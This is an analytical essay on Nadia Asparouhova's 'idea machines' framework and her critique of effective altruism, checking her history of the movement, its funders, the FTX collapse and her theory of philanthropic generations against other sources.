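# Nadia Asparouhova on effective altruism as a philanthropic and ideological force

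## Effective altruism as an "idea machine"

Nadia Asparouhova, who formerly published as Nadia Eghbal, is an independent researcher who studies the technology industry as a culture and how people pay for things that anyone can use. She spent five years on open source software, which is code that anyone may use and modify for free. Her report *Roads and Bridges* treated it as public infrastructure that somebody has to maintain, and her book *Working in Public* described the developers who maintain it. She also worked at GitHub, where many of those developers keep their code, at the research company Protocol Labs, and at the newsletter platform Substack, where she was the second employee, according to the podcast Idea Machines.

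Open source attracted Asparouhova because developers document it so thoroughly. In *I'm joining Protocol Labs*, she complained that people know "shockingly little" about structuring incentives in the modern world, and offered open source as a place to observe them. Her interest in who pays and who decides carried over to philanthropy. For two years she ran Helium Grants, which gave individuals $1,000 to $5,000 with no conditions. In the August 2022 interview *Nadia Asparouhova on public goods and peer production*, she defined philanthropy as "risk capital for public goods".

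Effective altruism is a philosophy and community that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others as much as possible. Its members compare causes before choosing one, whereas most donors start from something they already care about, and they try to act on their conclusions with their money or careers. Asparouhova is not a member. In June 2022 she told the podcast host Ben Yeoh, in Then Do Better's *Nadia Asparouhova*, that she had never really resonated with the concept of "doing good". In the same conversation, she said effective altruism was both overrated and underrated, but chose underrated if she had to pick.

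### The parts and what they do

Asparouhova admires how effective altruism is organised. In her essay *Idea machines*, published on 12 May 2022, she defines an idea machine as a network of operators, thinkers and funders, centred on an ideology, that turns ideas into outcomes. She concedes that the name is makeshift.

An idea machine starts with an ideology distinct enough to spread from person to person and attract people who find that they share it, which is roughly what Asparouhova means by a "memetic engine". A community then forms, whose members talk, argue and generate ideas. To go further, it needs an agenda, a statement of how its members will put the ideology into practice. Without one, Asparouhova thinks, they are only like-minded people with no common direction, though she adds that it's fine for a community to stay that way.

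Next, one or more major funders take up the agenda and pay for it, often contributing operating skill too. Without a funder, the ideas stay theory and the machine is, in Asparouhova's word, "inert".

Money and an agenda give members something to do. Some become operators, who run the projects that produce real-world results, the purpose of all the earlier stages. Others become scene builders, who look after the community, develop the agenda and bring in new people, so their work feeds back into the earlier stages. Either kind may help set up support organisations, which strengthen the group's values and good practices.

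Asparouhova doesn't always explain what happens when an idea machine lacks one of its parts. Critics often complain that effective altruism fails to attract operational talent, but she still ranks it as the best example of an idea machine, which suggests that a shortage of operators slows a machine without stopping it. She expected a lack of scene builders to limit the long-term cultural influence of "It's Time to Build", the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's 2020 call for Americans to build more, which had an ideology and plenty of money but very few people tending a community. She thinks a shared ideology now matches people who have projects with people who have money, as foundations used to do. Without that ideology, the two groups would have trouble finding each other.

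### Her history of effective altruism, checked

Asparouhova traces effective altruism to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, and to rationalism, here meaning an online culture devoted to reasoning better. The community grew up at Oxford University and on LessWrong, the rationalists' web forum. GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the ones with the best evidence, strengthened it, as did the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford. Asparouhova thinks the philosophy became an idea machine in the early 2010s, when Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former journalist and later his wife, became major funders through their foundation, Good Ventures.

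The organisations' own records support most of this account but complicate its order of events. GiveWell dates from 2007, before the community it supposedly bolstered. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our history*, the giving community Giving What We Can started in Oxford in 2009. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours followed in 2011, and the Centre began that year as an umbrella for the two. Asparouhova describes the Centre as housing both, which was slightly out of date by 2022 because Giving What We Can had moved to independent leadership in 2020, though the Centre still helped run its operations.

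Even the name "effective altruism" came after the organisations. In *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* (MacAskill, 2014), the Oxford philosopher Will MacAskill draws on his old emails to explain that the founders needed a legal name so that they could hire staff. Until then they had called someone like themselves a "super-hardcore do-gooder". As best he could reconstruct, seventeen people voted, and they chose "Centre for Effective Altruism" over options such as "Rational Altruist Community" and "Effective Utilitarian Community". Nobody planned for the public to see the name, and MacAskill had thought the idea too abstract to catch on. One commenter objected that he had given the LessWrong forum too little credit, since its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had written "effective altruist" in 2007. Yudkowsky replied that one early use hardly amounted to coining the term.

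Some of effective altruism's support organisations existed before the movement had a name. This doesn't weaken Asparouhova's model much, because the beliefs were there well before the name, but it is a reason not to read her list of parts as the order in which they appear.

The funders' story is well supported. Early in her research into giving, Tuna came across *The Life You Can Save*, in which the philosopher Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries can save lives at little cost to themselves. She told the Washington Post that the book was the catalyst (Cha, 2014, *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz*). A mutual friend then introduced Tuna and Moskovitz to Holden Karnofsky, a former hedge fund analyst who had co-founded GiveWell after failing to find out where his own $5,000 would do the most good.

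Tuna joined GiveWell's board in April 2011, and in December Good Ventures announced substantial grants to GiveWell's top-rated charities. She also spent the year talking to other philanthropists, but found that GiveWell matched her values most closely. By June 2012, the two organizations planned to "act as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped (Karnofsky, 2012, *GiveWell and Good Ventures*). They kept one list of priorities, divided the research between them and often interviewed the same job candidates. They remained separate organizations, each with full control of its own money, and would act independently if they could not agree.

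The joint project began as GiveWell Labs and became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*. It separated from GiveWell in 2017 and took its present name, Coefficient Giving, in November 2025. Asparouhova credits Moskovitz and Tuna with "incubating" Open Philanthropy, but the grantmaker says it started as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures. That account gives equal credit to GiveWell, a charity evaluator with no fortune behind it.

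Her account is weakest on how the agenda was set. She writes that the community largely shaped effective altruism's cause areas, and she mentions the EA Global conferences and the EA Forum, a discussion site. Yet the couple's own list began as a Google document that Tuna started in 2011, and it grew into a spreadsheet with hundreds of entries, from malaria to marijuana policy to asteroids. Cha reported that four full-time researchers, including Tuna and Karnofsky, assessed how many lives each problem affected and how badly, whether anyone could solve it, and how many capable people were already working on it. They dropped asteroids because NASA was already tracking the big ones. The remaining causes got a longer investigation, with as many as 50 conversations. By December 2014 the team had narrowed its interests to US policy, global catastrophic risks, international aid and science.

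The Centre for Effective Altruism began running EA Global in 2015, after the largest funders, Tuna and Moskovitz, already had their shortlist. The community may still have influenced that shortlist, since the team interviewed several hundred people, but in Asparouhova's model funders pay for an agenda that others have written, and these funders helped to write theirs. Tuna herself said in a 2026 interview, Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, that when she and Moskovitz started there was "no infrastructure for donors like us", so they built some.

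Asparouhova most admires how the community treats newcomers. Someone who asks where to start is offered options ranging from donating a share of their salary to working for, or founding, an organisation in one of the cause areas. The Centre's timeline supports her view. The Centre added local groups, student discussion courses that reached hundreds of people in 2020, and online introductory programmes in 2021. In 2022, the year of her essay, 208 student organisers completed eight weeks of mentoring. These figures count participants, but they don't measure the outcomes that an idea machine exists to produce.

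### A community without money, and the reverse

Her best example of what a funder adds is metascience, the study of how scientists work and how they could work better. In *Idea machines* she writes that metascience had a community but no funding, and for years was a good idea that nobody knew how to act on. It moved much faster after it found a home in progress studies and Schmidt Futures.

Asparouhova had given a fuller version two months earlier in *Understanding science funding in tech, 2011-2021*. She interviewed people in the field and found that their complaints had barely changed in ten years. Grants were slow, peer review favoured consensus over risk, and young scientists lost out. Technologists' remedies, however, did change. From 2011 to 2014, those who wanted to fix science started companies or invested in them. From 2015 to 2017, newly rich founders tried philanthropy, and Mark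 Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan pledged $3 billion over ten years towards curing, preventing or managing all disease. After 2018, funders began to coordinate and back projects jointly, and new institutes multiplied. Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques had been thinking about "focused research organisations", independent teams built around a single technical goal, for many years before anyone funded one.

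This is decent evidence that funders matter, but it supports a more complicated claim than the one in *Idea machines*. Money was plentiful in 2015, yet the field did not take off, which Asparouhova attributes to donors working separately. The community's own activity also mattered. Veterans told her that they had only recently discovered how many people shared their interest, thanks to essays, workshops and the new progress studies community. The pandemic, a crypto boom and cheap capital arrived in the same few years, so nobody can say how much the funders contributed. "Faster" here also means more organisations, not more discoveries. Her interviewees knew that their few billion dollars were small compared with the more than $100 billion a year that the US federal government spends on research.

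"No funding" is also wrong for one large branch of the field. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, built on a hedge fund fortune, put more than $60 million into metascience from 2012 onwards. Open Philanthropy's notes on a grant investigation from those years record informal conversations with Stuart Buck of the Arnold Foundation, which was already enthusiastic about the Center for Open Science, a body that promotes reproducible research. The psychologist Brian Nosek, who founded the Center, had been running replication experiments largely on volunteers' time. He hoped for about $50,000 a year to hire one researcher and got $5.25 million. This illustrates her mechanism better than the example she chose, because the people and the plan were already in place and a funder enabled them to proceed. But it fits her larger theory less well, because the funder was a conventional foundation.

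Asparouhova uses the model mainly as a diagnostic, to see which part a young network is missing. Her readings as of May 2022 were these:

| Network | What it had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Progress studies | Philosophy, community, first support organisations | An agenda and, with one exception, operating projects |
| Schmidt Futures | Agenda, money, infrastructure for operators | Much of a stated philosophy or community |
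| It's Time to Build | Ideology, money | A clear agenda, a visible community, support organisations |
| The network state (Balaji Srinivasan's theory of online communities that grow into states) | Philosophy, the beginnings of a community | An agenda, funders |
| Tools for thought (software meant to extend thinking) | Philosophy, community, talent | Enough money |

Progress studies grew out of a 2019 article in The Atlantic by Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who wanted an organised effort to understand how progress happens. It had readers, writers and a magazine, *Works in Progress*, but no list of things to do. The exception she allowed was the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Schmidt Futures, which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt set up in 2017, was close to the reverse. It could find talented operators and pay them,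 and it had helped to get focused research organisations going, but it spent less effort on explaining what it believed or gathering people who believed it too. (Schmidt Futures has also supported Asparouhova's own research.)

### Where the edges are

She distinguishes idea machines from movements, paradigm shifts and the giving of individual rich people. Movements, such as the campaign to build more housing, attract people who want to solve one particular problem, and they wind down if they succeed. An idea machine has a philosophy that outlasts any single problem, and it can adopt a movement and speed it up. Paradigm shifts are broader and have no leader. Her example is web3, the push to rebuild the internet on blockchains, which she considers too big and too scattered to be an idea machine. Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk have both made philanthropic bets and have devoted followings, but in 2022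 she saw no idea machine around either of them.

These distinctions are not clear-cut, and early in the same essay Asparouhova herself calls effective altruism a "movement". Schmidt Futures is harder to classify, because it was one donor's organisation and, by her account, light on philosophy and community. When members of the progress community discussed the essay, at least one was puzzled that a single entity could be an idea machine. Either an idea machine can fund operators and get results without much of a community, or one of the two homes she credits with rescuing metascience was not an idea machine.

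Asparouhova also calls an idea machine a "self-sustaining organism", but a few lines later says that without funding it is inert and needs fuel. Both can be true if "self-sustaining" refers to members and ideas rather than money. Members recruit members, and one idea prompts another, but nothing in the process reliably produces money. Effective altruism comes nearest to an exception because its members give. In its first year, Giving What We Can signed up 64 people, who together pledged $21 million. These were only pledges, however, while Open Philanthropy had directed nearly $1 billion in actual grants by late 2019. Asparouhova saw some evidence of stagnation in the late 2010s, until a second major funder, the crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, "breathed new life into the machine". By this account, effective altruism sustained its own membership and culture but depended on outsiders for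 money.

She also chose her examples, networks of different sizes and ages, because they have the similar shape she uses them to demonstrate. To find out whether an agenda or a major funder is really necessary, one would have to look at groups that had every part and achieved nothing, and at groups that got results with a part missing. She doesn't attempt this or claim to. The host of the Idea Machines podcast had independently arrived at the same term for what he took to be the same thing. That two people in overlapping circles noticed a pattern is weak evidence for it, and doesn't show which parts are needed to get results.

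The essay had an effect as a checklist almost at once. A few weeks before publishing it, Asparouhova had asked one of the progress community's organisers whether the field had an agenda. He was lukewarm about the idea. He thought specific groups might draw up their own agendas, but that a top-down one for the whole community could become institutionalised and constrain creativity. After the essay came out, he came to support a shared agenda, provided it was meant to inspire people and not to restrict them, and announced that he would start identifying and ranking causes.

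The replies showed why he had hesitated. One member wanted an agenda specific enough to produce results but not so specific that petty disagreements drove people away, and suggested technologies, media and regulation as headings. Another answered that an agenda couldn't do both, because anything actionable, such as housing rules or nuclear licensing, would become political and divide people. One participant asked whether it would help to get a progress-minded person appointed to run the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The answer was probably not much, because state restrictions, environmental review and local opposition would still stand in the way. In Asparouhova's model an agenda only benefits a movement, but in this discussion it also carried the risk that members might leave. Someone also mentioned that parts of LessWrong had resisted becoming a movement for fear of what it would do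 to their thinking.

Progress studies later gained some of what it had lacked in 2022. In 2025 Open Philanthropy launched the Abundance and Growth Fund, which pays for research and advocacy against regulatory barriers to housing and infrastructure, among other things. The donors included Collison and Good Ventures, the foundation that had funded effective altruism.

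## Why she thinks philanthropy needs more than effective altruism

Asparouhova praises effective altruism's machinery, but she opens *Idea machines* by arguing that the movement can't do philanthropy's job alone. She objects mostly to its lack of rivals. Until recently, she argues, someone with an expensive idea for improving public life and no wish to run a startup had about two places to take it, the effective altruists and the investor Peter Thiel. She expects the movement to keep growing but never to dominate, because it is so "morally opinionated", and she doesn't mind that.

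Set out in steps, her argument goes like this:

1. Philanthropy is a market of ideas for public goods, and private money pays for them.
2. Markets of ideas, such as startups or the news media, are healthy when many people try different things.
3. People want different futures, so a complex social problem has no single solution waiting for someone to find it.
4. Effective altruism, taken literally, holds that there is an objectively best approach and that we can discover it.
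5. So no one school of thought can "solve" social questions, and philanthropy needs many schools.

### Who picks the winners?

Much of this argument depends on a weak comparison with startups. A startup that makes something nobody wants runs out of money, so investors can back many unusual ideas and let customers decide which survive. A charity gets its money from donors, while the people it serves usually pay nothing and have no competing charity to switch to. A programme that does little for them can therefore run for decades if its donors stay happy.

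Cash transfers are a partial exception, since recipients decide what to buy, though someone else still decides who gets the cash. GiveWell has tried to fill the gap by supporting a survey, published in 2019, in which the research group IDinsight asked roughly 2,000 people in poor communities in Kenya and Ghana how they would trade saved lives against higher incomes. They put more weight on saving lives, especially young children's, than GiveWell had, and GiveWell revised its weights partly for that reason. The survey gives recipients some say, though much less than a market would.

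More idea machines wouldn't fix this, because ten ideologies with ten sets of loyal donors could all have the same problem. The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen raises the same worry about effective altruism's own organisations in a set of notes where he tries to work out why he is not an effective altruist (Nielsen, 2022). He worries that most of them have no expiry date and face little competition that would make the better ones outgrow the worse.

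Funders in her market do compete in one way, for people with ideas. Asparouhova observes that grantees tend to see each other as rivals because they all depend on the same one or two funders, whereas startup founders can shop around. Her example is charter cities, new cities with their own rules. Their advocates failed to win over effective altruists, were associated with Thiel for a while as "seasteading", went years without a home, and then found one in the progress movement, so a single funder's rejection was no longer final. This helps the people who run projects, but the number of funders doesn't show whether it also helps the eventual residents of a charter city.

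Step 4 also conflates ranking the ways to reach a goal with ranking the goals themselves. Someone who wants fewer children to die of malaria can ask whether bed nets or spraying saves more lives per dollar without believing that everybody should fund malaria work. But effective altruists also compare goals, and there Asparouhova's objection has some force. Nielsen quotes Peter Singer's view that, in a world with this much extreme poverty, giving to opera houses and museums probably isn't the most good anyone can do. An opera lover could disagree with Singer without being mistaken about the evidence.

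Asparouhova is reluctant to rank causes herself. When Ben Yeoh asked which causes outside effective altruism she rated, she replied that she was "oddly sort of agnostic" about what people do with their money and mostly wanted more of them to experiment. Her answer is consistent, but it doesn't explain how to judge the experiments. If "good" means something different to everyone, ten funders will try ten things without anyone learning which of them worked. She could answer that each funder should judge the work by that funder's own aims. That seems right, but each funder would still need an honest way of checking, and checking is a large part of what effective altruists have to teach.

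### Instrumental and expressive value

Asparouhova's second argument doesn't depend on markets. She borrows it from Peter Frumkin, a scholar of philanthropy, who distinguishes a gift's instrumental value, which is what the gift achieves, from its expressive value, which lies in the giver acting on, and showing, what they care about. A man who gives to the hospice that looked after his mother gets expressive value from the gift even if another hospice would have done more with the money.

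Asparouhova thinks effective altruism heavily favours the instrumental side, which she notes is "ironically" a form of self-expression too. One of Nielsen's stories supports her point. A friend of his donated a kidney to a stranger in 2011 after reading that the risk of death in surgery was about 1 in 3,000. The friend's reasoning was partly instrumental, since he compared the
donation to sacrificing himself to save 3,000 people, but he also expressed who he wanted to be, adding, "I want to be the kind of person who'd do that".

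Asparouhova says that giving up expressive value to donate wherever GiveWell tells her "feels like I might as well just pay more taxes". The feeling is hard to argue with, but the comparison doesn't hold up well. Tax is compulsory, while a GiveWell donor picks the adviser and can drop it next year. Foreign aid has also long taken only about 1 percent of the US federal budget, so an extra dollar of tax would rarely pay for bed nets. Asparouhova doesn't mention one difference that counts against GiveWell, which is that taxpayers get a vote on who spends their money and its donors don't. Her comparison still supports the narrower point that a donor who defers completely contributes only money, and some people want to contribute their judgement as well.

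Effective altruists answer this by keeping separate budgets. Nielsen reports that many of them set aside some "warm fuzzies" money for giving that makes them feel good. Julia Wise, an early member, used to ask herself in the supermarket whether she needed ice cream as much as a poor woman needed a vaccine for her child, which made shopping maddening. She and her husband then decided how much they would give over the next six months and treated the rest as theirs to spend. In 2019 she wrote an essay titled *You have more than one goal, and that's fine*.

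Nielsen isn't satisfied, because he thinks people shouldn't have to justify caring for their children as an exception to a rule about doing the most good, and that the number of exceptions suggests something is wrong with the rule. He distinguishes a strong effective altruism, in which the principle is central to a person's life, from a weak one, in which it guides how they use part of their income. Asparouhova's objection works against the strong version, but somebody who gives a tenth of their salary on GiveWell's advice and does as they please with the rest has not given up much. Nielsen says the drawback of the weak version is that it starts to look like the ordinary wish to live well and do some good.

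### Can effective altruists just agree with her?

Nielsen calls the movement's usual way of handling critics "EA judo". The critic says that bed nets, AI safety or randomised trials are the wrong way to do good, and the effective altruist answers that this is a useful contribution to the search for the right way. He estimates that at least half of the outside criticism he hears fails because the critic has joined that search without noticing.

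Whether the move works on Asparouhova depends on what she means by pluralism. She might mean that nobody knows which approaches will succeed, so society should try many. An effective altruist can accept that and build it into a grant strategy. Or she might mean that people's goals differ and no common scale ranks them, so there is no "most good" to find. The comparison with startups suggests the claim about ignorance, while the sentence about everyone having "a different vision for the world" suggests the claim about values. She doesn't separate the two, but only the claim about values fundamentally conflicts with effective altruism.

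Open Philanthropy had built much of the argument from ignorance into its policy six years earlier. In his 2016 essay *Worldview Diversification*, Holden Karnofsky considered a funder torn between outlooks that favour proven charities for the global poor, farm animals, or preventing global catastrophes. Judged by any one of these outlooks, the others can look almost worthless. Karnofsky proposed putting significant resources behind each outlook that he and his colleagues found highly plausible, whereas a strict maximiser would give everything to the one with the highest expected value. His practical reasons were that the best grants under any one outlook run out and that knowing several fields keeps options open. His ethical reason was that people holding these different outlooks might well agree in advance to share the money if they didn't know which of them would end up with it.

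Karnofsky's essay *Hits-based Giving*, from the same year, addresses the charge that effective altruists treat social problems as a solvable game. He wrote that Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work with a more than 90 percent chance of failure if the possible gain was large enough. He expected a few enormous successes to account for most of the good, as they account for most of the returns in startup investing. His precedents included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill. He warned that demanding strong evidence or expert consensus beforehand would rule out many such grants.

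So the largest funder did not quite practise the literal effective altruism of step 4. Asparouhova partly acknowledges this in her last footnote, which says that the movement has already split informally into several schools and suggests that it lend its infrastructure to "multiple branches, or denominations". But she would be right to object that diversification inside one institution is limited, because the same small group decides which outlooks are plausible enough to deserve a share. An outlook that the group finds silly gets nothing, however many people hold it, and its supporters need another funder. Hits-based giving also keeps the aim of doing the most good, and changes how much uncertainty a maximiser will accept in pursuing it.

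Nielsen states the claim about values more clearly than Asparouhova does. He holds that there are many goods, which we can't measure against each other or add up, and that treating them as one quantity is a useful tool but a bad foundation. He adds an argument about "illegible" work, meaning work whose worth nobody can yet state or count, such as early-stage science or a new kind of sculpture. Effective altruists tend to respond by offering to measure it. Nielsen thinks the most creative work will always happen just outside what people have learned to measure. If so, a philanthropy that waits for its advisers to understand a project will keep missing the best ones. Hits-based giving reduces this problem, but someone still has to estimate how big the hit would be.

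The two critics developed their views partly in conversation with each other. Nielsen released his notes three weeks after *Idea machines*, and he thanks Asparouhova for conversations and for comments on a draft. He admits that he has no alternative to offer, and compares himself to someone who criticises a diet of ice cream and chocolate bars without providing better food. Asparouhova's answer would be to let other people develop alternatives.

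### Did the measuring come from finance?

Asparouhova also writes that effective altruism's obsession with outcomes is a "relic" of an earlier wave of philanthropy, which began in the 1990s and grew out of management consulting and investment banking. Although people associate effective altruism with tech, she calls it "genetically more similar to McKinsey", the consulting firm. If she is right, tech founders who treat effective altruism as their natural way of giving have adopted one from consulting and finance. That gives them a reason to invent their own, though it wouldn't show that effective altruism's measurements are wrong.

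Behind this is a theory about generations of wealth. As Asparouhova explained it to Yeoh in June 2022, each boom makes a group of people rich in a new way. They conclude that the world works like the thing that made them rich, and their philanthropy is an attempt to impose that view. She distinguishes three groups so far:

| Generation | Source of its money | What it trusts | How it gives, or might |
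|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, or "Davos" | Banking, consulting and the early tech industry | Measurement, efficiency, global institutions | Large foundations, impact investing |
| Startup, or "trad tech" | The software startups of the 2010s | Talented individuals without credentials | Bets on people who might overturn an institution |
| Crypto | Digital currencies | Rules in code, with no leader | Tools for people to build their own worlds (she thought it too early to know) |

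She developed the contrast between finance and startups in a 2023 essay for Tablet, *Silicon Valley's Civil War*. It describes a Davos elite, dominant from the late 1990s to the late 2010s, that treated improving society as a management consulting problem. Its members saw themselves as citizens of the world, and she believes they neglected their own country. She also gives them credit, saying that the Gates Foundation single-handedly revived malaria research. She contrasts them with investors such as Marc Andreessen, who value talent over credentials and would rather bypass institutions than work through them.

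Some of the evidence fits the lineage she traces for effective altruism. GiveWell's founders, Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, had both worked at the hedge fund Bridgewater. Like Davos philanthropists, effective altruists disregard national borders when choosing causes, and malaria has been one of their main ones.

But the resemblance doesn't show that one came from the other, and effective altruism's ideas have an older source. In 1972, Singer published his argument that distance makes no moral difference, about two decades before the wave of philanthropy that supposedly produced the movement. The Oxford founders were philosophers, and Nielsen traces much of the movement's vocabulary to moral philosophy and welfare economics. Even GiveWell doesn't fit this origin story well, since it grew out of frustration with the charities of the time, after years of supposedly businesslike philanthropy.

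Some people also moved from effective altruism into finance. McBain (2023), in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion*, begins with a moral philosopher advising a gifted American student who wants to do the most good to consider becoming a banker. Effective altruists call this "earning to give". Because the movement sent people to trading firms, the presence of traders in it is weak evidence about its origins.

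Tech people may measure just as much as effective altruists do. In *Tech Strikes Back*, an essay for The New Atlantis, Asparouhova writes that founders in the 2010s copied a method of adjusting their products step by step in response to customer feedback. Nielsen repeats a joke that effective altruist organisations that went through Y Combinator, the best-known training programme for startups, came out "much more interested in graphs that go up and to the right".

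Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* presents nearly the opposite view, that effective altruism gives a thin philosophical veneer to Silicon Valley's "same old impulses". This view may explain why some rich people in tech liked effective altruism, but like Asparouhova's account, it has trouble explaining why the movement began among philosophers in Oxford.

### Where Bankman-Fried belongs

In December 2022, a month after Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX went bankrupt, Asparouhova told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Bankman-Fried belonged "squarely in the finance crowd". He made his fortune in crypto, which would suggest the third row of the table, but she argued that his motives were inseparable from utilitarianism and effective altruism, and that effective altruism is closer to Wall Street than to startups.

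Asparouhova assumes that effective altruism comes from finance in order to place him, so this can't also serve as evidence for that. A better argument is that he spent his first years after university as a trader at the Wall Street firm Jane Street and then went into crypto to trade. But his giving suggests a different origin. His Future Fund gave budgets to individuals it thought talented and let them choose the grants, a practice Asparouhova had cited in *Idea machines* as typical of the new, decentralised philanthropy.

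Patel asked whether Jeff Bezos also belonged in the finance crowd, since he came from a hedge fund and chose to sell books after looking at a graph of internet growth. Asparouhova called him "kind of a weird one" and put him with the startup elite because of how he behaves now. He criticises Davos-type institutions, and she linked him to Altos, a research venture that was hiring leading scientists away from universities at very high salaries.

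That answer is reasonable about Bezos, but it weakens her theory. If the source of a fortune shapes how its owner gives, then Bankman-Fried should give like a crypto person and Moskovitz, with his Facebook fortune, should bet on brilliant individuals. He and Tuna used a spreadsheet instead. If she assigns people to generations by their behaviour, she can place all of them, but the generation no longer explains the behaviour. She also classifies Bill Gates and Pierre Omidyar this way, grouping them with the old elite even though they made their money in software and online auctions.

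In *Rewriting the Californian Ideology* (2025), published in American Affairs, Asparouhova amends her theory by saying that earlier tech philanthropists, not yet sure what they believed, often copied "the globalist Davos playbook" with its spreadsheets and cost calculations. This accounts for Moskovitz much better than the talk of genetics did, since he could have learned to give from people unlike himself. It also weakens the theory's prediction, because newly rich donors may imitate old money for their first decade or so, and nothing in the theory specifies when they stop. The newer style she describes, in which donors look for projects that are "big if true", sounds a lot like what Karnofsky recommended in 2016.

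The main numbers in that essay come from a 2017 study by David Broockman, Greg Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra. They found that 24 percent of tech elites wanted a hands-off government, compared with 44 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans. Tech elites also combined support for redistribution with dislike of regulation in a way no other group in the study did. This is decent evidence that people who got rich in tech share an unusual outlook. But these figures compare them with voters. To support the theory, we would need to compare them with people who got rich in finance, preferably by looking at their donations.

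By 2025 Asparouhova had also come to see effective altruism as part of tech rather than an outsider from Wall Street. In the American Affairs essay, she lists it as one of seven movements within tech, a "carryover from the early 2010s". The others are progress, abundance, the New Right, American dynamism, the tech ethicists and the network state. She writes that effective altruists tend to think government basically works, while the abundance movement wants to reform it. That distinction was already blurring, since Open Philanthropy had launched its fund for abundance and growth that year.

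The seven movements are roughly what she had asked for in 2022, although several put more effort into politics than into giving money away. She was not altogether pleased with the result, writing that so many people now had the money to back their ideas that nobody, including the public and the press, "knows whom to pay attention to".

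## Funders, the FTX collapse and how long the movement can last

In May 2022 effective altruism had two very rich backers. Asparouhova thought the newer one, Sam Bankman-Fried, had revived the movement, but she also suspected that his philanthropy might break away from the rest of it. In *Idea machines*, she listed his Future Fund, then a few months old, as a separate, emerging idea machine and nicknamed it "EA (SBF's Version)".

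It didn't have time to become one, because FTX went bankrupt six months later. A judge eventually sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. The Future Fund had committed about $160 million by September 2022. Its staff resigned in the week of the bankruptcy, and charities that had planned around its promised grants never got the money. Some charities that had already received grants had to return the money. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, returned about $26.8 million to FTX's bankruptcy estate.

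### What she said afterwards

Asparouhova's interview with Dwarkesh Patel came out on 15 December 2022. They must have recorded it after the FTX collapse, because Patel began by saying that the news about Bankman-Fried made it "perfect timing". She discussed how long effective altruism might last in a few spoken answers, in a conversation that also covered Shakespeare and city government, so these comments are less worked out than her essays.

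Patel asked Asparouhova whether she would bet against effective altruism once Will MacAskill died. She said she would not, because the movement had enough "true believers" in the next rank down to keep going even if all its leaders disappeared tomorrow. She contrasted it with smaller communities built around one charismatic founder, which can fall apart when the founder goes.

Asparouhova was less relaxed about money. She said Dustin Moskovitz had funded effective altruism for a very long time without walking away, but Bankman-Fried had "carried a lot of risk". When a community relies on one funder and that funder disappears, she said, everything else "kind of falls apart". She added that she had no "preciousness" about communities lasting forever. She doesn't necessarily think it's bad if a community gets ten years of funding, outlives its usefulness and winds down.

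Her answers about leaders and money seem to conflict, since a movement that survives losing its leaders might still collapse without its funder. *Idea machines* suggests that they can be reconciled, because without money the members would still meet, argue and donate what they could, but most of the projects would stop.

### Why an ending doesn't bother her

Asparouhova tolerates the idea of movements ending because of the history of foundations, which she regards as the twentieth century's homes for idea machines. John D. Rockefeller popularised foundations in the 1910s. He first sought a federal charter that would have limited his foundation's life to 50 or 100 years. When that failed, he got a state charter instead, and American foundations have been free to last forever. She told Patel that Rockefeller wanted foundations to end eventually, though the limits may have been partly a concession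 to a Congress that distrusted him.

By the 1950s the large foundations were powerful enough for Congress to investigate whether they were manipulating public opinion. René Wormser, a lawyer on that investigation, called them a "cartel". The Tax Reform Act of 1969 restrained them with public reporting, a minimum annual payout and strict limits on political activity. Asparouhova gives the minimum as 5 percent of the endowment, a figure that Congress settled on some years later. She thinks idea machines survived the Act but were pushed into looser forms, just as startup founders would find another type of company if the government regulated the usual one heavily enough.

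Asparouhova's biggest worry about a permanent foundation is who ends up running it. Her example is the Ford Foundation. She says its trustees were people Henry Ford would never have wanted, and that they spent his family's money as they saw fit until his grandson quit the board in frustration. She mistakenly says Ford created the foundation shortly before he died; his son Edsel set it up in 1936, eleven years before Henry's death. But the family did lose control of what its fortune paid for. Asparouhova, who has received Ford Foundation money herself, said she wasn't criticising the foundation's views.

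Stricter instructions wouldn't solve this, because a charter can leave trustees looking for lighthouse keepers to support long after anyone needs lighthouse keepers. When Patel asked Asparouhova how she would run a thousand-year endowment, she suggested, off the cuff, a committee whose members serve short terms, perhaps with a contest in each generation to decide who spends the money. She'd rather people did interesting work for 10, 20 or 50 years and let that be the legacy. She also worries that the children of self-made billionaires will become an ordinary aristocracy, and she sees this as one reason to spend a fortune within a lifetime. Bill Gates has since said he will close his foundation in 2045.

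In Asparouhova's view, an idea machine avoids the problem because it has no endowment to keep it running once people stop believing in its ideology. But people can go on believing in something long after it has stopped being useful, and a community can drift from its founders' aims as easily as a board can.

Permanence has also been useful at times. The Rockefeller Foundation began the crop research that led to the Green Revolution in 1943, thirty years after it opened and six years after its founder died. A ten-year limit would have prevented that work, but a fifty-year limit would have left time for it. Asparouhova concedes that an endowment lets a foundation keep its institutional memory and pursue a long agenda without constantly raising money. An endowment could also have helped the Future Fund's grantees when FTX collapsed in November 2022.

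Asparouhova dates the start of effective altruism to 2009, so its ten years had already passed when FTX failed. Whether it should have wound down then depends on whether it was still useful, and she gives no way to judge that.

### Did everything else fall apart?

In *Building sustainable momentum*, the Centre for Effective Altruism's chief executive wrote that after FTX collapsed, "downward spirals posed a potentially existential risk to EA's future". Engagement with the Centre's programmes fell moderately through 2023 and 2024. While the Centre was looking for a new chief executive, its board was open to strategies other than promoting effective altruism's principles. In 2025 engagement rose by 20 to 25 percent, exceeding targets of 7.5 to 10 percent.

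Two years of moderate decline followed by a recovery is roughly what we would expect if Asparouhova is right to be confident in the members. However, the collapse removed only one of the two big funders. Moskovitz and Tuna kept giving through Open Philanthropy, which also supported the Centre, and some of the leaders stayed. So nobody has yet seen what effective altruism would do without its leaders or its main source of money.

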